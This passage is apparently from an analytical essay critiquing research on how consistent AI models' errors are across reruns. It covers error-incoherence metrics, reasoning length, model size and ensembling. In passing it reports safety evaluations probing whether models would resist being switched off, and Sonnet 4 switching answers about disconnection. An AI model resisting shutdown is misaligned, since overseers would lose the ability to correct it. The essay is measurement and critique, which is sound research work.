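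In the example with one tempting wrong answer, a model that is right half the time has an average error of 13.8. The geometric mean of 1 and 10⁻¹² is 10⁻⁶ for both A and B, so the average list gives each a probability of one half. The bias is 0.69, the variance is 13.1, and the error-incoherence is about 0.95, compared with 0.5 under the Brier form.

If the model is right nine times in ten, the geometric mean is about 0.06 for A and less than a ten-billionth for B. After rescaling, the average list gives the right answer a probability of almost 1, so almost no bias remains and the error-incoherence is practically 1. The geometric mean works much like a majority vote here, because the more common answer gets nearly all the probability. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, the error-incoherence is 0, as with the Brier form.

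If the constant were 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻¹², the penalty for a confident mistake would halve, but the bias of the half-right model would stay at 0.69, so its error-incoherence would fall from 0.95 to 0.90.

The table adds two kinds of model that never settle on one wrong answer. All the cases assume four options and a model that picks exactly one in each run.

| Behaviour over many runs | Brier form | KL form |
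|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| Always wrong, spread evenly over the three wrong answers | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Random guessing among all four | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| Right half the time, otherwise one wrong answer | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Right nine times in ten, otherwise one wrong answer | 0.9 | about 1 |

Hägele and colleagues say that a score of 1 means a model's errors are random. But a model that guesses entirely at random scores 0.5 under the Brier form, well below a model that answers correctly nine times in ten. The average of random guesses is still far from the right answer, and that distance counts as bias. The KL form comes closer to their description, but it also gives the nearly perfect model a higher score than the random one. Comparisons within one form are still meaningful, and the researchers report similar trends under both, but a higher score under either form does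 not necessarily mean that a model behaves more randomly.

### Letting the model say how sure it is

The gap between the two forms is widest when models put all the probability on one option. Hägele and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to give a probability for every option, and the main results for these models use those answers. They describe this format only for these three, so the Qwen3 models presumably picked a letter, as in the examples above.

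The purpose was to let a model express doubt without changing its answer from run to run. Suppose A is right and the model cannot decide between A and B. If it picks one at random each time, its error-incoherence under the Brier form is 0.5. If it writes "50 percent each" every time, its error-incoherence is 0, because its answer does not vary.

The Brier and KL forms also give closer results when the model states probabilities. A model that gives A a probability of 0.9 in half its runs and 0.1 in the other half, with the remaining probability always on B, scores 0.39 under the Brier form and 0.42 under the KL form. The extreme KL values in the table come from probabilities of exactly zero.

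Of the three models, o4-mini gave unreadable answers most often, but in fewer than 2 percent of cases at any reasoning budget. When the older Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models gave unreadable answers, the researchers replaced each one with equal probabilities for all the options. The penalty for such an answer is 0.75 under the Brier form, more than a third of the penalty for a confident mistake. Under the KL form it is about 1.4, a twentieth of the penalty for a confident mistake. The two forms can therefore give different results for models that often fail to follow the answer format.

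### Why not just count right and wrong answers?

Counting mistakes seems more natural than either form. Each run's error is 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong, and the model's central answer is its most common one. In the version that Hägele and colleagues took from Domingos, the bias is 1 if the central answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and the variance is the chance that a run gives a different answer from the central one.

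Departing from the most common answer adds to the error when that answer is right, but can reduce the error when it is wrong. Suppose a model answers two questions with two options each, and is right 90 percent of the time on the first and 40 percent on the second. On the first question, the bias is 0 and the variance is 0.1, which add up to the error of 0.1. On the second, the bias is 1 and the variance is 0.4, but the error is 0.6, so the variance has to be subtracted. Averaged over both questions, the bias is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, but the error is only 0.35. Since bias and variance don't add up to the error, variance is no longer a share of it.

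Domingos shows that with more than two options, runs that differ from the most common answer reduce the error only when they give the right answer, so the amount to subtract also depends on which answers those runs give. Hägele and colleagues therefore report the average bias and variance in this form but do not calculate error-incoherence from them.

No cleverer definition would solve the problem. Pfau derives the split for every Bregman divergence, a way of measuring distance built from a bowl-shaped function F:

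D(x‖y) = F(x) − F(y) − F′(y) × (x − y).

This is the height of the curve at x above the straight line that touches it at y. For lists of probabilities, the slope F′ becomes a gradient. If F(x) = x², the formula gives the squared distance, (x − y)², and a different choice of F gives the KL divergence. Heskes proved that, under mild conditions, only these distances and their close relatives allow error to be split cleanly into bias and variance, and that counting mistakes does not allow this.

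### Unit tests and reruns

For coding, Hägele and colleagues used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix a reported problem in a real software project. Unit tests, which are small automatic checks of the code, show whether the fix works. A task usually counts as solved only if every test passes, but they recorded each test separately, as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, over 30 runs.

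If a test passes in a fraction m of runs, it contributes 1 − m to the error, (1 − m)² to the squared bias and m(1 − m) to the variance. The researchers average each of these over the tests in a task, add up the averages across tasks, and divide as before.

Error-incoherence is the probability that a randomly chosen failed test would pass if the model ran the same task again, with every task's tests given the same total weight in the random choice. A test that passes with probability m appears among the failures in proportion to 1 − m and passes an independent rerun with probability m. The probability across all tests is therefore the sum of m(1 − m) divided by the sum of 1 − m, which is the definition of error-incoherence.

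For instance, a task might have two tests, one that passes in 15 of 30 runs and one that never passes. Of the 45 failures, 15 are on the first test, where a rerun has a 1/2 chance of passing, and 30 are on the second, where a rerun always fails. A rerun of a randomly chosen failure therefore has a 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 chance of passing. The formula gives the same result, since the variance is 0.125, the error is 0.75, and 0.125 / 0.75 = 1/6.

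The measure doesn't reflect how a test came to fail. If a model writes thirty different faulty repairs and the same tests fail each time, its error-incoherence is 0. Each run was limited to an hour and 250 messages, and when a model hit either limit, the researchers recorded the tests as if it had changed nothing. A model that takes a different approach every time but always hits a limit therefore also has an error-incoherence of 0.

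### Open-ended answers

The researchers also used AI safety questions from a collection called Model-Written Evals, such as whether a model would resist being switched off. In the multiple-choice version, the target is the option labelled as safe, so bias means a consistent preference for unsafe answers. When the researchers removed the options and let the models answer freely, they no longer had a correct answer to compare the responses with.

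They therefore measured variance alone. A separate OpenAI model turned each final answer, without the reasoning before it, into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The researchers averaged the 30 embeddings for each question and calculated their mean squared distance from that average. Bias and total error can't be calculated without a target, so this number is not a fraction of total error and can't be compared with error-incoherence. It includes differences between good answers as well as bad ones, so two polite refusals in different words would add a little to it.

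### How the measure can rise when a model improves

Halving both bias and variance leaves error-incoherence unchanged, so in that sense it is separate from total error. Sohl-Dickstein accepted a critic's point that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as fully coherent on this measure, however often it is wrong.

But the ratio depends on how often a model succeeds. Suppose a small model always fails a certain test, and a larger one passes it 30 percent of the time. Error-incoherence is 0 for the small model and 0.3 for the larger one, even though the larger model fails less often and may be no more erratic in any ordinary sense. Some variance has to appear whenever a model moves from always failing a test to sometimes passing it.

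For unit tests, error-incoherence can't exceed the share of tests that the model passes, with every task given equal weight. It equals that share if every test passes equally often, and it is 0 if each test either always passes or always fails. A model that passes 20 percent of its tests therefore can't score above 0.2, while one that passes 80 percent can score as high as 0.8.

Improvement can also lower a model's error-incoherence. Suppose a model passes ten tests 80 percent of the time and always fails ten others. Its error-incoherence is 1.6 / 12, or about 0.13. If further training makes it pass the first ten every time, only the consistent failures remain and the score drops to 0, even though the model fails the other ten just as it did before. Bias and variance have to be examined separately to distinguish this case from one where the errors themselves became more consistent. Hägele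 and colleagues also plot the two separately for many of their experiments.

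## Do errors become less consistent the longer a model works?

In experiments from 2025, Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less consistent the longer a model worked, for every model and every kind of task they tried. As in the last section, errors are consistent only in the narrow sense that a model's runs of the same task go wrong in the same way. Hägele and colleagues call the drop in consistency their most robust finding, and the correlation is well supported. It is much less clear that working longer causes the inconsistency. A model's uncertainty about the answer may cause both the longer reasoning and the less consistent answers.

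The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. All came out in 2025, and newer models have since replaced them. They are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Reasoning length is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in that chain.

### Sorting questions by length

For GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, the researchers averaged each question's reasoning length over all its runs. They sorted the questions by this average, divided them into equal groups and calculated error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model, though more steeply for some families than for others. Within the Qwen3 family, the levels and slopes were nearly identical at every model size, even though the larger models got more questions right.

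On the coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the researchers counted actions instead, each a round in which a model issues a command and reads the result. On short tasks, o3-mini had the lowest error-incoherence, but it also had the steepest rise as the number of actions grew. o4-mini started higher and rose less. Counting tokens gave similar trends. Oddly, o3-mini solved more of the tasks on which it took more actions, apparently because it did badly whenever it barely engaged with a task. A test that never passes adds no variance, so this may partly explain the steep rise in o3-mini's error-incoherence.

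The safety questions, on subjects such as self-preservation, gave noisier results. Hägele and colleagues show the multiple-choice results only for question sets with a noticeable trend, which may make the pattern look more uniform than it is. When the models answered freely, the variance of their answers grew with reasoning length in nearly all the sets. In an example chosen for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every run when asked about being disconnected.

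The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Each model predicted a step, took it, and predicted the next one from its new position. Error-incoherence again rose with the number of steps. But these models ran without randomness, so the variance came from 4,096 different starting points. The experiment shows that small mistakes can build up over a long sequence, but not that repeated runs of one task become less consistent as they get longer.

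On GPQA, both bias and variance were larger for the questions with longer reasoning, and error-incoherence rose because variance grew faster. The models were also less accurate on those questions. In the simplest case, with one tempting wrong answer, that drop in accuracy alone would have lowered error-incoherence.

### Hard questions take longer

Sorting questions by how long models work on them also sorts them by difficulty. Students take longer on hard exam questions and disagree more about the answers, but the extra time doesn't cause the disagreement. The models tended to spend longest on the same questions, and they got more of those questions wrong. Newer models behave similarly. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a study of decisions made partway through long tasks, two versions of GPT-5.6 produced the most reasoning on the group of questions where their accuracy was lowest.

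Mistakes in the answer key could add to the pattern. They count as bias, and they make up a larger share of the measured error on easy questions, where a model makes few errors of its own. Suppose 2 of 100 easy questions have wrong keys, and on each of the other 98 a model is right 97 percent of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. Its error-incoherence under the Brier form is then 0.58, compared with 0.97 if the key had no mistakes.

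Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter runs of the same question to remove the effect of difficulty. They split each GPQA question's runs at the median reasoning length, and each coding task's runs at the median number of actions. On both benchmarks, error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, while average accuracy was similar. Both halves contain the same questions and answer keys, so neither difficulty nor a faulty key can easily explain the gap.

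A model's short and long runs can be equally accurate but differ in error-incoherence. In an invented example, the model always gets one question right in its short runs and always gives the same wrong answer to another. In its long runs, it gets each question right half the time. Accuracy is 50 percent in both halves, but error-incoherence under the Brier form is 0 for the short runs and 0.5 for the long ones.

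The similar accuracy may hold only for these models and benchmarks. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that wrong answers often have longer chains of thought than right ones.

### Does the length itself cause the inconsistency?

The median split still doesn't show that longer runs cause inconsistency, because nobody assigned the lengths. If a model happens to recall the relevant fact, the run ends quickly. If it switches between two options, the run takes longer and could end with either. Uncertainty would then cause both the longer runs and the inconsistent answers. *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) gives this idea some support. Longer responses to a problem had a higher density of words like "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" than shorter responses to the same problem, even when both were correct. Hägele and colleagues looked at "Wait" alone.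 They found that Qwen3's error-incoherence was higher on the MMLU general-knowledge questions where the word was more frequent, but they found no clear relation on GPQA.

One critic of the paper proposed that the questions alone could explain why errors vary more in longer runs. For many questions, short plausible arguments support only one or two of the options, while long ones can support more. In a physics problem, for instance, two lines of calculation might lead to A, while reaching B, C or D would take a longer argument with several extra assumptions. A model that picked plausible arguments at random would then give more varied answers in its long runs, even if it stayed coherent throughout.

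The existing results are inconclusive. The nearly identical slopes across Qwen3 sizes fit the critic's explanation, since all the sizes answered the same questions, but the models also share much of their training, which could also explain the similarity. The different slopes of the other families fit the critic's explanation less well. Error-incoherence also rose in the small optimizer models, which had no answer options to justify, so the critic's explanation can't account for every case.

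A better experiment would randomly assign how long a model works, using extra work that can't lead to a different answer. For example, researchers could make the model complete 0, 50 or 500 steps of unrelated bookkeeping between reading a question and answering it. If long work itself makes errors inconsistent, error-incoherence should rise with the number of steps. It should stay flat if length is only a symptom of doubt, or if the critic is right, because bookkeeping can't justify another option.

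*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) made three small models derived from DeepSeek-R1 keep reasoning by replacing the stop marker with the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop. In one setting, accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 percent as the average chain of reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 percent at nearly 16,000. The paper also measured the spread of the smallest model's answers, which widened as the forced thinking went on.

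So forcing a model to continue can make its answers more varied. But the word "Wait" also prompts the model to reconsider, which may lead it to an argument for another option, so this experiment can't rule out the critic's explanation. Hägele and colleagues add that a model made to continue by inserted words may not behave like one that thinks for a long time on its own.

### Asking a model to think for longer

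Users can also make a model think longer by raising its reasoning budget. The settings were low, medium and high for OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and ranged from 1,024 to about 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. On GPQA, larger budgets made all three models more accurate. They also made the OpenAI models' errors slightly more consistent, but not Sonnet 4's.

The effect of a larger reasoning budget was far smaller than the gap in consistency between a model's long and short runs at a fixed budget, and where it appeared, it made errors more consistent. This counts against the simplest reading of the main finding, that every extra token of thought adds noise, because a larger budget would then have made errors clearly less consistent. The result is easier to explain if long runs are a sign of uncertainty, because a larger budget lengthens runs whether or not the model is uncertain. Hägele and colleagues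 think larger budgets probably help models to backtrack and correct their mistakes, but the companies haven't published how the settings work.

Larger budgets do not always improve accuracy either. In *The Tasteful Agent*, moving from the lowest to the highest setting changed the accuracy of the two GPT-5.6 models by −0.2 and +2.2 percentage points.

A more drastic comparison is between a model that reasons and the same model with its reasoning switched off. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared these two modes in two sizes of Qwen3 on five benchmarks, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77. The models made fewer mistakes when reasoning, so the two modes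 failed on different sets of problems. But the result held in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to problems where both modes had failed at least twice.

This result may be compatible with the 2026 paper, even though models that reason produce far more text than those that don't, because Althoubi's measure leaves out the runs that end in the right answer. If a model is right half the time and otherwise always picks B, its wrong answers always coincide, yet its error-incoherence under the Brier form is 0.5. Reasoning may leave a model with fewer distinct mistakes, while the model still switches between the right answer and one common mistake when its chains are longest.

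### Averaging several runs

Ensembling, or averaging the answers of several runs, is a more dependable way to make answers consistent. Hägele and colleagues ran o4-mini 320 times on each GPQA question. They averaged the probabilities it gave to each option over groups of up to 32 runs, then compared ten groups that had no runs in common. The variance between groups fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias stayed the same.

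If a single run has a squared bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.2, its error-incoherence is 0.5. Averaging four runs cuts the variance to 0.05 and error-incoherence to 0.2, and averaging 32 cuts error-incoherence to about 0.03. This arithmetic holds for any independent runs scored by squared distance, so the experiment confirms the theory but provides little information about o4-mini in particular.

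Ensembling also uses computation better than one very long chain does, at least for the small models that Ghosal and colleagues tested. They split the same number of tokens across several separate runs and took a majority vote, which gave up to 20 percent higher accuracy than forcing the model to keep thinking in one long chain.

However, neither averaging nor voting can correct a mistake that most runs share. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (Shen and Yao, 2026) examined questions on which the majority of 20 runs was wrong. The wrong runs often gave the same answer, and on many questions all of them did. Such agreement was more common in models built for reasoning. As a remedy, Shen and Yao consulted three other models whenever a model's answer partway through its reasoning differed from its final answer. This raised the accuracy of two small Qwen3 models by an average of 3.05 and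 2.45 percentage points, though some of the gain may have come from the other models being stronger.

Ensembling is also hard to use when a model takes actions, because a company can't average 32 emails the model has already sent the way it can average 32 answers to a chemistry question. Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to make errors more consistent as well, but many real actions can't be corrected afterwards.

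### Several causes behind one number

Another reader of the paper argued that error-incoherence mixes together failures with different causes, and distinguished three:

- **Lost context.** The model takes in an important fact or instruction early on, but thousands of tokens later it no longer affects what the model does.
- **Failure to look.** The danger is one question or one command away, and the model goes ahead without checking.
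- **Bad judgement.** The model has all the relevant information in view and still does the wrong thing, because its training gave it poor guidance for that situation.

The reader also proposed testing failed runs by repeating the forgotten information just before the crucial decision. If the model now acts correctly, the cause was lost context. Researchers would then give the model an explicit way to ask for more information before a risky step. If it asks and avoids the mistake, the cause was a failure to look. If it still fails after both changes, the cause was bad judgement. The reader expected few failures from bad judgement, and expected lost context to explain most of the rise in inconsistency on longer tasks, since the other two causes should not depend much on task length.

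Nobody appears to have run these tests. The first needs a control, because a reminder also signals that something is important and so might help even if the model had forgotten nothing. Researchers could compare the reminder with an equally long one about some harmless detail.

The scheme fits coding agents better than exam questions. GPQA questions are short and give the model nothing to look up, so a failure to look things up can't explain why error-incoherence rises on GPQA. Bad judgement is also an unlikely source of inconsistency, because a model with poor guidance may make the same bad choice every time, which counts as bias.

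If lost context is the main cause, runs of the same task should start out alike and diverge late. The evidence on timing is mixed. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares repeated runs of agents from 11 model families and finds a gradual drift away from the sequence of tools that successful runs use, with no single early mistake behind it. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) analyses 1,140 runs by six models and finds that they diverge mostly in the early steps. Most of these differences were harmless. The agents reliably chose the same tools in the same order but varied the details they entered, and only the choice and order of tools predicted success.

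An experiment on safety prompts also suggests that runs diverge early. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cut chains of thought short at various points and let the model continue several times from each cut. When the cut came a fifth of the way through the chain, the continuations led to nearly the same outcome, with a variance below 0.2 on a scale that goes up to 1. The variance shrank further with later cuts, as expected when less of the chain remains. On prompts like these, most of the differences between complete runs must therefore arise near the start, which does not fit well with the idea that noise builds up over a long chain.

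### Newer models and longer tasks

Nobody seems to have repeated the median split on the strongest models of late 2026, but results still differ between runs. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed all three attempts on 19.2 percent of the general tasks and had mixed results on another 10.0 percent. The figures for its successor, Opus 4.8, were 8.7 and 16.1 percent. OpenAI's figures moved in the same directions from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer models failed less often overall, but they solved more of the tasks they failed on at least one other attempt. These comparisons do not vary task length.

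*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) varies task length. In one set of tasks, which involved controlling a body, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93 percent at the shortest length to 41, 26 and then 7 percent as the tasks grew longer. The standard deviation between runs rose from 6 percentage points to 17 and 23, then fell back to 6. These figures are rough because there were only three runs at each length. Claude Sonnet 4's results also varied most at an intermediate length.

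A simple calculation produces the same rise and fall in variation. Suppose each step of a task has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, and one mistake ruins the task. In a 69-step task, about half of the runs succeed, so the results vary as much as they can. In a 500-step task, fewer than 1 run in 100 succeeds, so nearly all the results are the same again. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) derives a similar curve, but notes that real mistakes tend to come in clusters, because a confused agent usually stays confused.

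In this example, error-incoherence would instead fall with every added step, because on a single pass-or-fail test it equals the pass rate. The rise on SWE-bench must therefore have occurred because the longer tasks had relatively more tests that sometimes passed and sometimes failed, and relatively fewer that failed every time.

The rise in error-incoherence can't continue indefinitely, because the share of tests passed limits how high it can go, and almost every run fails once tasks are long enough. To find out whether the trend extends to week-long tasks, researchers would need a score that distinguishes between kinds of failure.

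## Do larger models make less consistent errors?

The results on size are much less uniform than those on length. Hägele and colleagues compared small and large models on the same questions. The large models' errors were more consistent from run to run on easy questions, but about as consistent as the small models' errors, or slightly less so, on the hardest ones. This comparison comes closest to testing the hot mess hypothesis itself, though it measures coherence only by the consistency of errors and uses size as a proxy for intelligence.

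### Easy and hard questions

Most of the evidence comes from the Qwen3 family of models, which share one design and reason before they answer. The largest has 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers separated easy questions from hard ones by sorting them by how long this largest model reasoned about each, then splitting the list into equal groups. GPQA's human difficulty labels would have given different groups, because models reasoned for about equally long on each of the three hardest categories.

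Larger models got more answers right at every difficulty level, and improved fastest on the hardest questions. On MMLU, error-incoherence fell with model size on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. They found the same split on GPQA. When they fitted one formula to predict error-incoherence from both model size and reasoning length, reasoning length had by far the stronger effect.

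They repeated the comparison with Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, two families that reason at length only when a prompt asks them to. Gemma 3 comes in four sizes, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. On MMLU, its error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups and rose slightly in the hardest. Llama 3 was the exception, with no rise even on the hardest MMLU questions. On GPQA, error-incoherence on the hardest questions tended to increase with size in these families too. For GPQA, the researchers had to remove the worked examples from the prompt, because the examples gave answers without reasoning and the models copied them by skipping the reasoning.

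The sorting method may exaggerate the split for Qwen3, because the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, is used to sort the questions by difficulty and is also one of the models compared. Some questions will be unusually hard for that model in particular, and its long reasoning will put them in the hardest group. Since a model's errors tend to be less consistent on the questions it reasons about longest, this makes the largest model look especially inconsistent in the hardest group and especially consistent in the easiest. The smaller models are less affected because the questions they find unusually hard are partly different. The effect may be small, since the models' reasoning lengths agree closely, but the rise in inconsistency on the hardest questions is also small. Sorting by the reasoning length of a model outside the comparison would avoid the problem.

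### Why the trends split

Hägele and colleagues attribute the split to how fast bias and variance fall as models grow. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group of questions. Variance fell quickly on easy questions but slowly on hard ones, and in the hardest group it fell more slowly than bias.

Researchers often describe such trends with power laws, in which an error shrinks in proportion to a power of the model's size, N. If squared bias shrinks as N^(−β) and variance as N^(−γ), then

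Variance / Squared bias ∝ N^(β − γ),

so error-incoherence rises with size whenever β is larger than γ. Suppose the two parts start out equal, and each tenfold increase in size halves the squared bias but cuts the variance by only a fifth. Error-incoherence then goes from 0.50 to 0.62 to 0.72, even though both parts of the error keep shrinking.

Variance falls slowly on hard questions, perhaps partly because models are beginning to solve questions they used to fail. If a model picks the right answer with probability p and otherwise always picks the same wrong one, its variance under the Brier form is 2p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. Raising p from 90 to 99 percent removes most of the variance, raising it from 50 to 60 percent removes hardly any, and raising it from 10 to 20 percent adds some. The bias falls in all three cases.

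An invented example shows how much of the published pattern this could produce. Each group has 100 questions. On two of them, both models always give the same wrong answer, perhaps because the answer key is mistaken. On the other 98, each model answers correctly with the probability shown and otherwise picks one tempting wrong answer.

| Questions | Model | Chance of being right | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
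|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small | 90% | 6.0 | 17.6 | 0.75 |
| Easy | Large | 99% | 4.0 | 1.9 | 0.33 |
| Hard | Small | 50% | 53.0 | 49.0 | 0.48 |
| Hard | Large | 60% | 35.4 | 47.0 | 0.57 |

The squared bias falls by about a third in both groups, while the variance falls by 89 percent on the easy questions and 4 percent on the hard ones. Error-incoherence therefore falls on easy questions and rises on hard ones, as it did for Qwen3. But the large model makes the same mistakes as the small one, only less often, so it has not become more erratic in any ordinary sense. The KL form changes in the same directions, falling from 0.83 to 0.33 on the easy questions and rising from 0.91 to 0.95 on the hard ones.

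The example can't be the whole explanation, because under the Brier form it gives the small model a higher error-incoherence on easy questions than on hard ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. But the example does show that the split is weak evidence of any change in how models go wrong, since rerunning a model also fixes more failures once it begins to solve questions it used to always fail.

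Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing a small and a large model only on questions that both get right equally often. Any remaining difference in error-incoherence would have to come from how their wrong answers are spread over the options.

### Small models that imitate an optimizer

The clearest rise with size comes from the small models that the researchers trained to imitate an optimizer. The surface they had to descend has the formula

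f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b).

Here x is a position described by four numbers, b is the lowest point, and the matrix A sets how sharply the surface curves in each direction. The researchers chose A so that the surface curves 50 times as sharply in the steepest direction as in the shallowest, which makes it more like a long, narrow valley than a round bowl. The experiment had four stages.

1. A hand-written optimizer descended the surface from 20,000 random starting points, for 4,096 steps each. It always stepped in the steepest downhill direction, and every step had a length of 0.005. This gave about 80 million pairs of a position and the correct next step.
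2. The researchers wrote all these numbers as strings of digits and signs, and trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the step from the position. The smallest had about 47,000 parameters and the largest about 5 million.
3. They placed each trained model at 4,096 starting points and let it take 2,048 steps from each. During training, a model had always seen correct positions. Now it had to continue from wherever its own last step had taken it, so its mistakes could accumulate.
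4. They compared the final positions with the lowest point. The bias is how far the average final position is from that point, and the variance is how widely the final positions are scattered around their average.

Single-step predictions improved with model size, following a smooth power law. In the long descents, bias fell much faster than variance as models grew, so error-incoherence rose. The smaller models followed the correct path for a while, then lost it and got stuck, which limited how far their final positions scattered. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

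However, this variance differs from the kind that the Qwen3 experiments measured. It comes only from the different starting points, because the researchers used greedy decoding, which involves no randomness. Across reruns from the same point, error-incoherence would have been 0 at every size.

Measuring across starting points also tends to give good models a high error-incoherence score. Steepest descent works the same way on opposite sides of the bowl, so if the starting points lie evenly around the lowest point, then for every descent that ends slightly to one side of it, another ends equally far to the other side. The average final position is the lowest point itself, so the bias is 0. The hand-written optimizer still has some error, because its steps have a fixed length and it keeps stepping back and forth across the bottom. All of that error is variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.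 A model that never moves also scores 1, because its final positions are just the starting points.

A model can have bias here only if it treats one side of the bowl differently from the other, for instance by drifting left wherever it starts. In the experiment, this lopsidedness shrinks faster with model size than the rest of the error does. As a model gets closer to perfectly imitating the optimizer, its error-incoherence should approach the optimizer's own score of 1, so we would expect the measured rise even if larger models are no messier. It is also doubtful that a small model's lopsidedness resembles a wrong goal, as critics of the paper have said.

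Sohl-Dickstein defends using such small systems on the grounds that scaling laws for a model's total error have often held from toy systems to highly capable models. That is a good reason to study them, but the parts of that error may not follow scaling laws even when the total does. Hägele and colleagues cite earlier work in which variance first rose with model size and then declined, so a trend measured over a limited range of sizes could reverse. The largest model in the toy experiment has 5 million parameters, and the largest Qwen3 model is about 6,400 times bigger. On that model's hardest questions, the rise was already much less clear than in the toy experiment.

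### The dispute over how to sum up

The abstract of the 2026 paper states that "in several settings, larger, more capable models are more incoherent than smaller models". *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM, accepts that this is technically true but calls it a selective emphasis. On RobertM's reading, coherence in the paper's sense stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments. The obvious exceptions were the toy optimizer and Gemma 3 on the hardest questions, while the increases in incoherence for Qwen3 looked like noise.

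RobertM originally made a stronger claim, that coherence increased with size in almost every experiment. A commenter objected that there was no clear pattern among the commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were more consistent than those of o3-mini and o4-mini on some tasks and less consistent on others. Claude Opus 4, although more powerful than Sonnet 4, was less consistent on a set of questions about survival instinct. RobertM agreed that the wording was sloppy and changed it. These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of size, because the companies trained their models differently and don't publish how large they are.

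Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments. He pointed out that two of the three panels in the paper's main figure on size show a robust positive relation between intelligence and error-incoherence, and only the Qwen3 panel is mixed. But one of those two panels shows the 2023 survey, which collected opinions and measured no errors. The other shows the toy optimizer, whose variance doesn't come from reruns. Only the Qwen3 panel shows whether a larger model's mistakes vary more when it repeats a task. His count covers only the main figure, so it leaves out the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 results in the appendix, which bear on the same question.

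Sohl-Dickstein's conclusion from the experiments is more modest, and the evidence supports it better. He wrote that greater intelligence "does not consistently reduce the incoherence of errors on fixed tasks". One family in which error-incoherence doesn't fall on hard questions is enough to establish that, and there are several. The first version of the researchers' online summary said that making models larger "doesn't reliably reduce incoherence on hard problems". RobertM went too far in writing that the paper's own evidence contradicted the item containing this sentence. The item's heading, about supercoherence, did claim too much, but the sentence fairly describes the hardest groups.

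In the revised summary, the researchers describe the second finding as "an inconsistent relationship between model intelligence and error incoherence". They had already used this description in a Twitter thread, and even the commenter who defended the paper thought it was "spot on". They also changed the sentence about hard problems to say that larger models are more accurate but that size "doesn't reliably reduce error incoherence". The new sentence is more precise about what was measured, but it omits "on hard problems", so readers can no longer tell from it that size usually did make errors more consistent on easy questions.

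Hägele and colleagues still use the stronger wording in a caption in their revised summary, where they write that larger and more intelligent systems are "often" more incoherent in their errors. The matching section of the paper opens with "sometimes". In their conference abstract, they describe the effect of size as "task and experiment dependent", which is the most accurate of the three versions.

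### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Separate research has examined whether different models make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Two models agreed substantially more often if they shared a developer or underlying architecture, or if each was more accurate. The results were similar with other measures of agreement. The researchers conclude that as models improve, their errors are converging.

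This need not contradict a rise in error-incoherence with size, because the measure, like Althoubi's, leaves out runs that end in the right answer. Two models can share every wrong answer even if each switches between that answer and the right one from run to run.

There is still a connection. On any one question, two models can't share a wrong answer more often than they repeat their own wrong answers, on average. Let q[c] and r[c] be the probabilities that the first and second model choose wrong option c, given that they are wrong. If their runs are independent, they agree with probability Σ q[c] × r[c]. Two failed runs of the first model agree with probability Σ q[c]², and two of the second with probability Σ r[c]². Since (q[c] − r[c])² is never negative,

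Σ q[c] × r[c] ≤ ½ (Σ q[c]² + Σ r[c]²).

If two models choose the same wrong answer 80 percent of the time when both are wrong, for example, then a single model's wrong answers on repeated attempts at a question must match at least 80 percent of the time, averaged over the two models. Strong agreement between models therefore means their wrong answers fall mostly on a few options. If accurate models do agree more, their remaining inconsistency on multiple-choice questions probably comes mostly from switching between the right answer and a common mistake.

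Some of the agreement among accurate models may come from mistakes in the tests' answer keys. If the key is wrong on 2 of 100 questions, two models that always give the true answer will appear to fail on those 2 and to agree both times. Weaker models make many mistakes of their own, which hide this effect. Kim and colleagues mention a related limitation: their measure treats all wrong answers as equally wrong. Some may be closer to the truth, and more accurate models may choose them for that reason.

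Shared mistakes are a particular problem for people who use models to check one another. If one model gives the same wrong answer on every run, they might ask a second model to judge it, but that works poorly when the second model would have made the same mistake.

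## Is variation between runs the kind of coherence that the risk argument needs?

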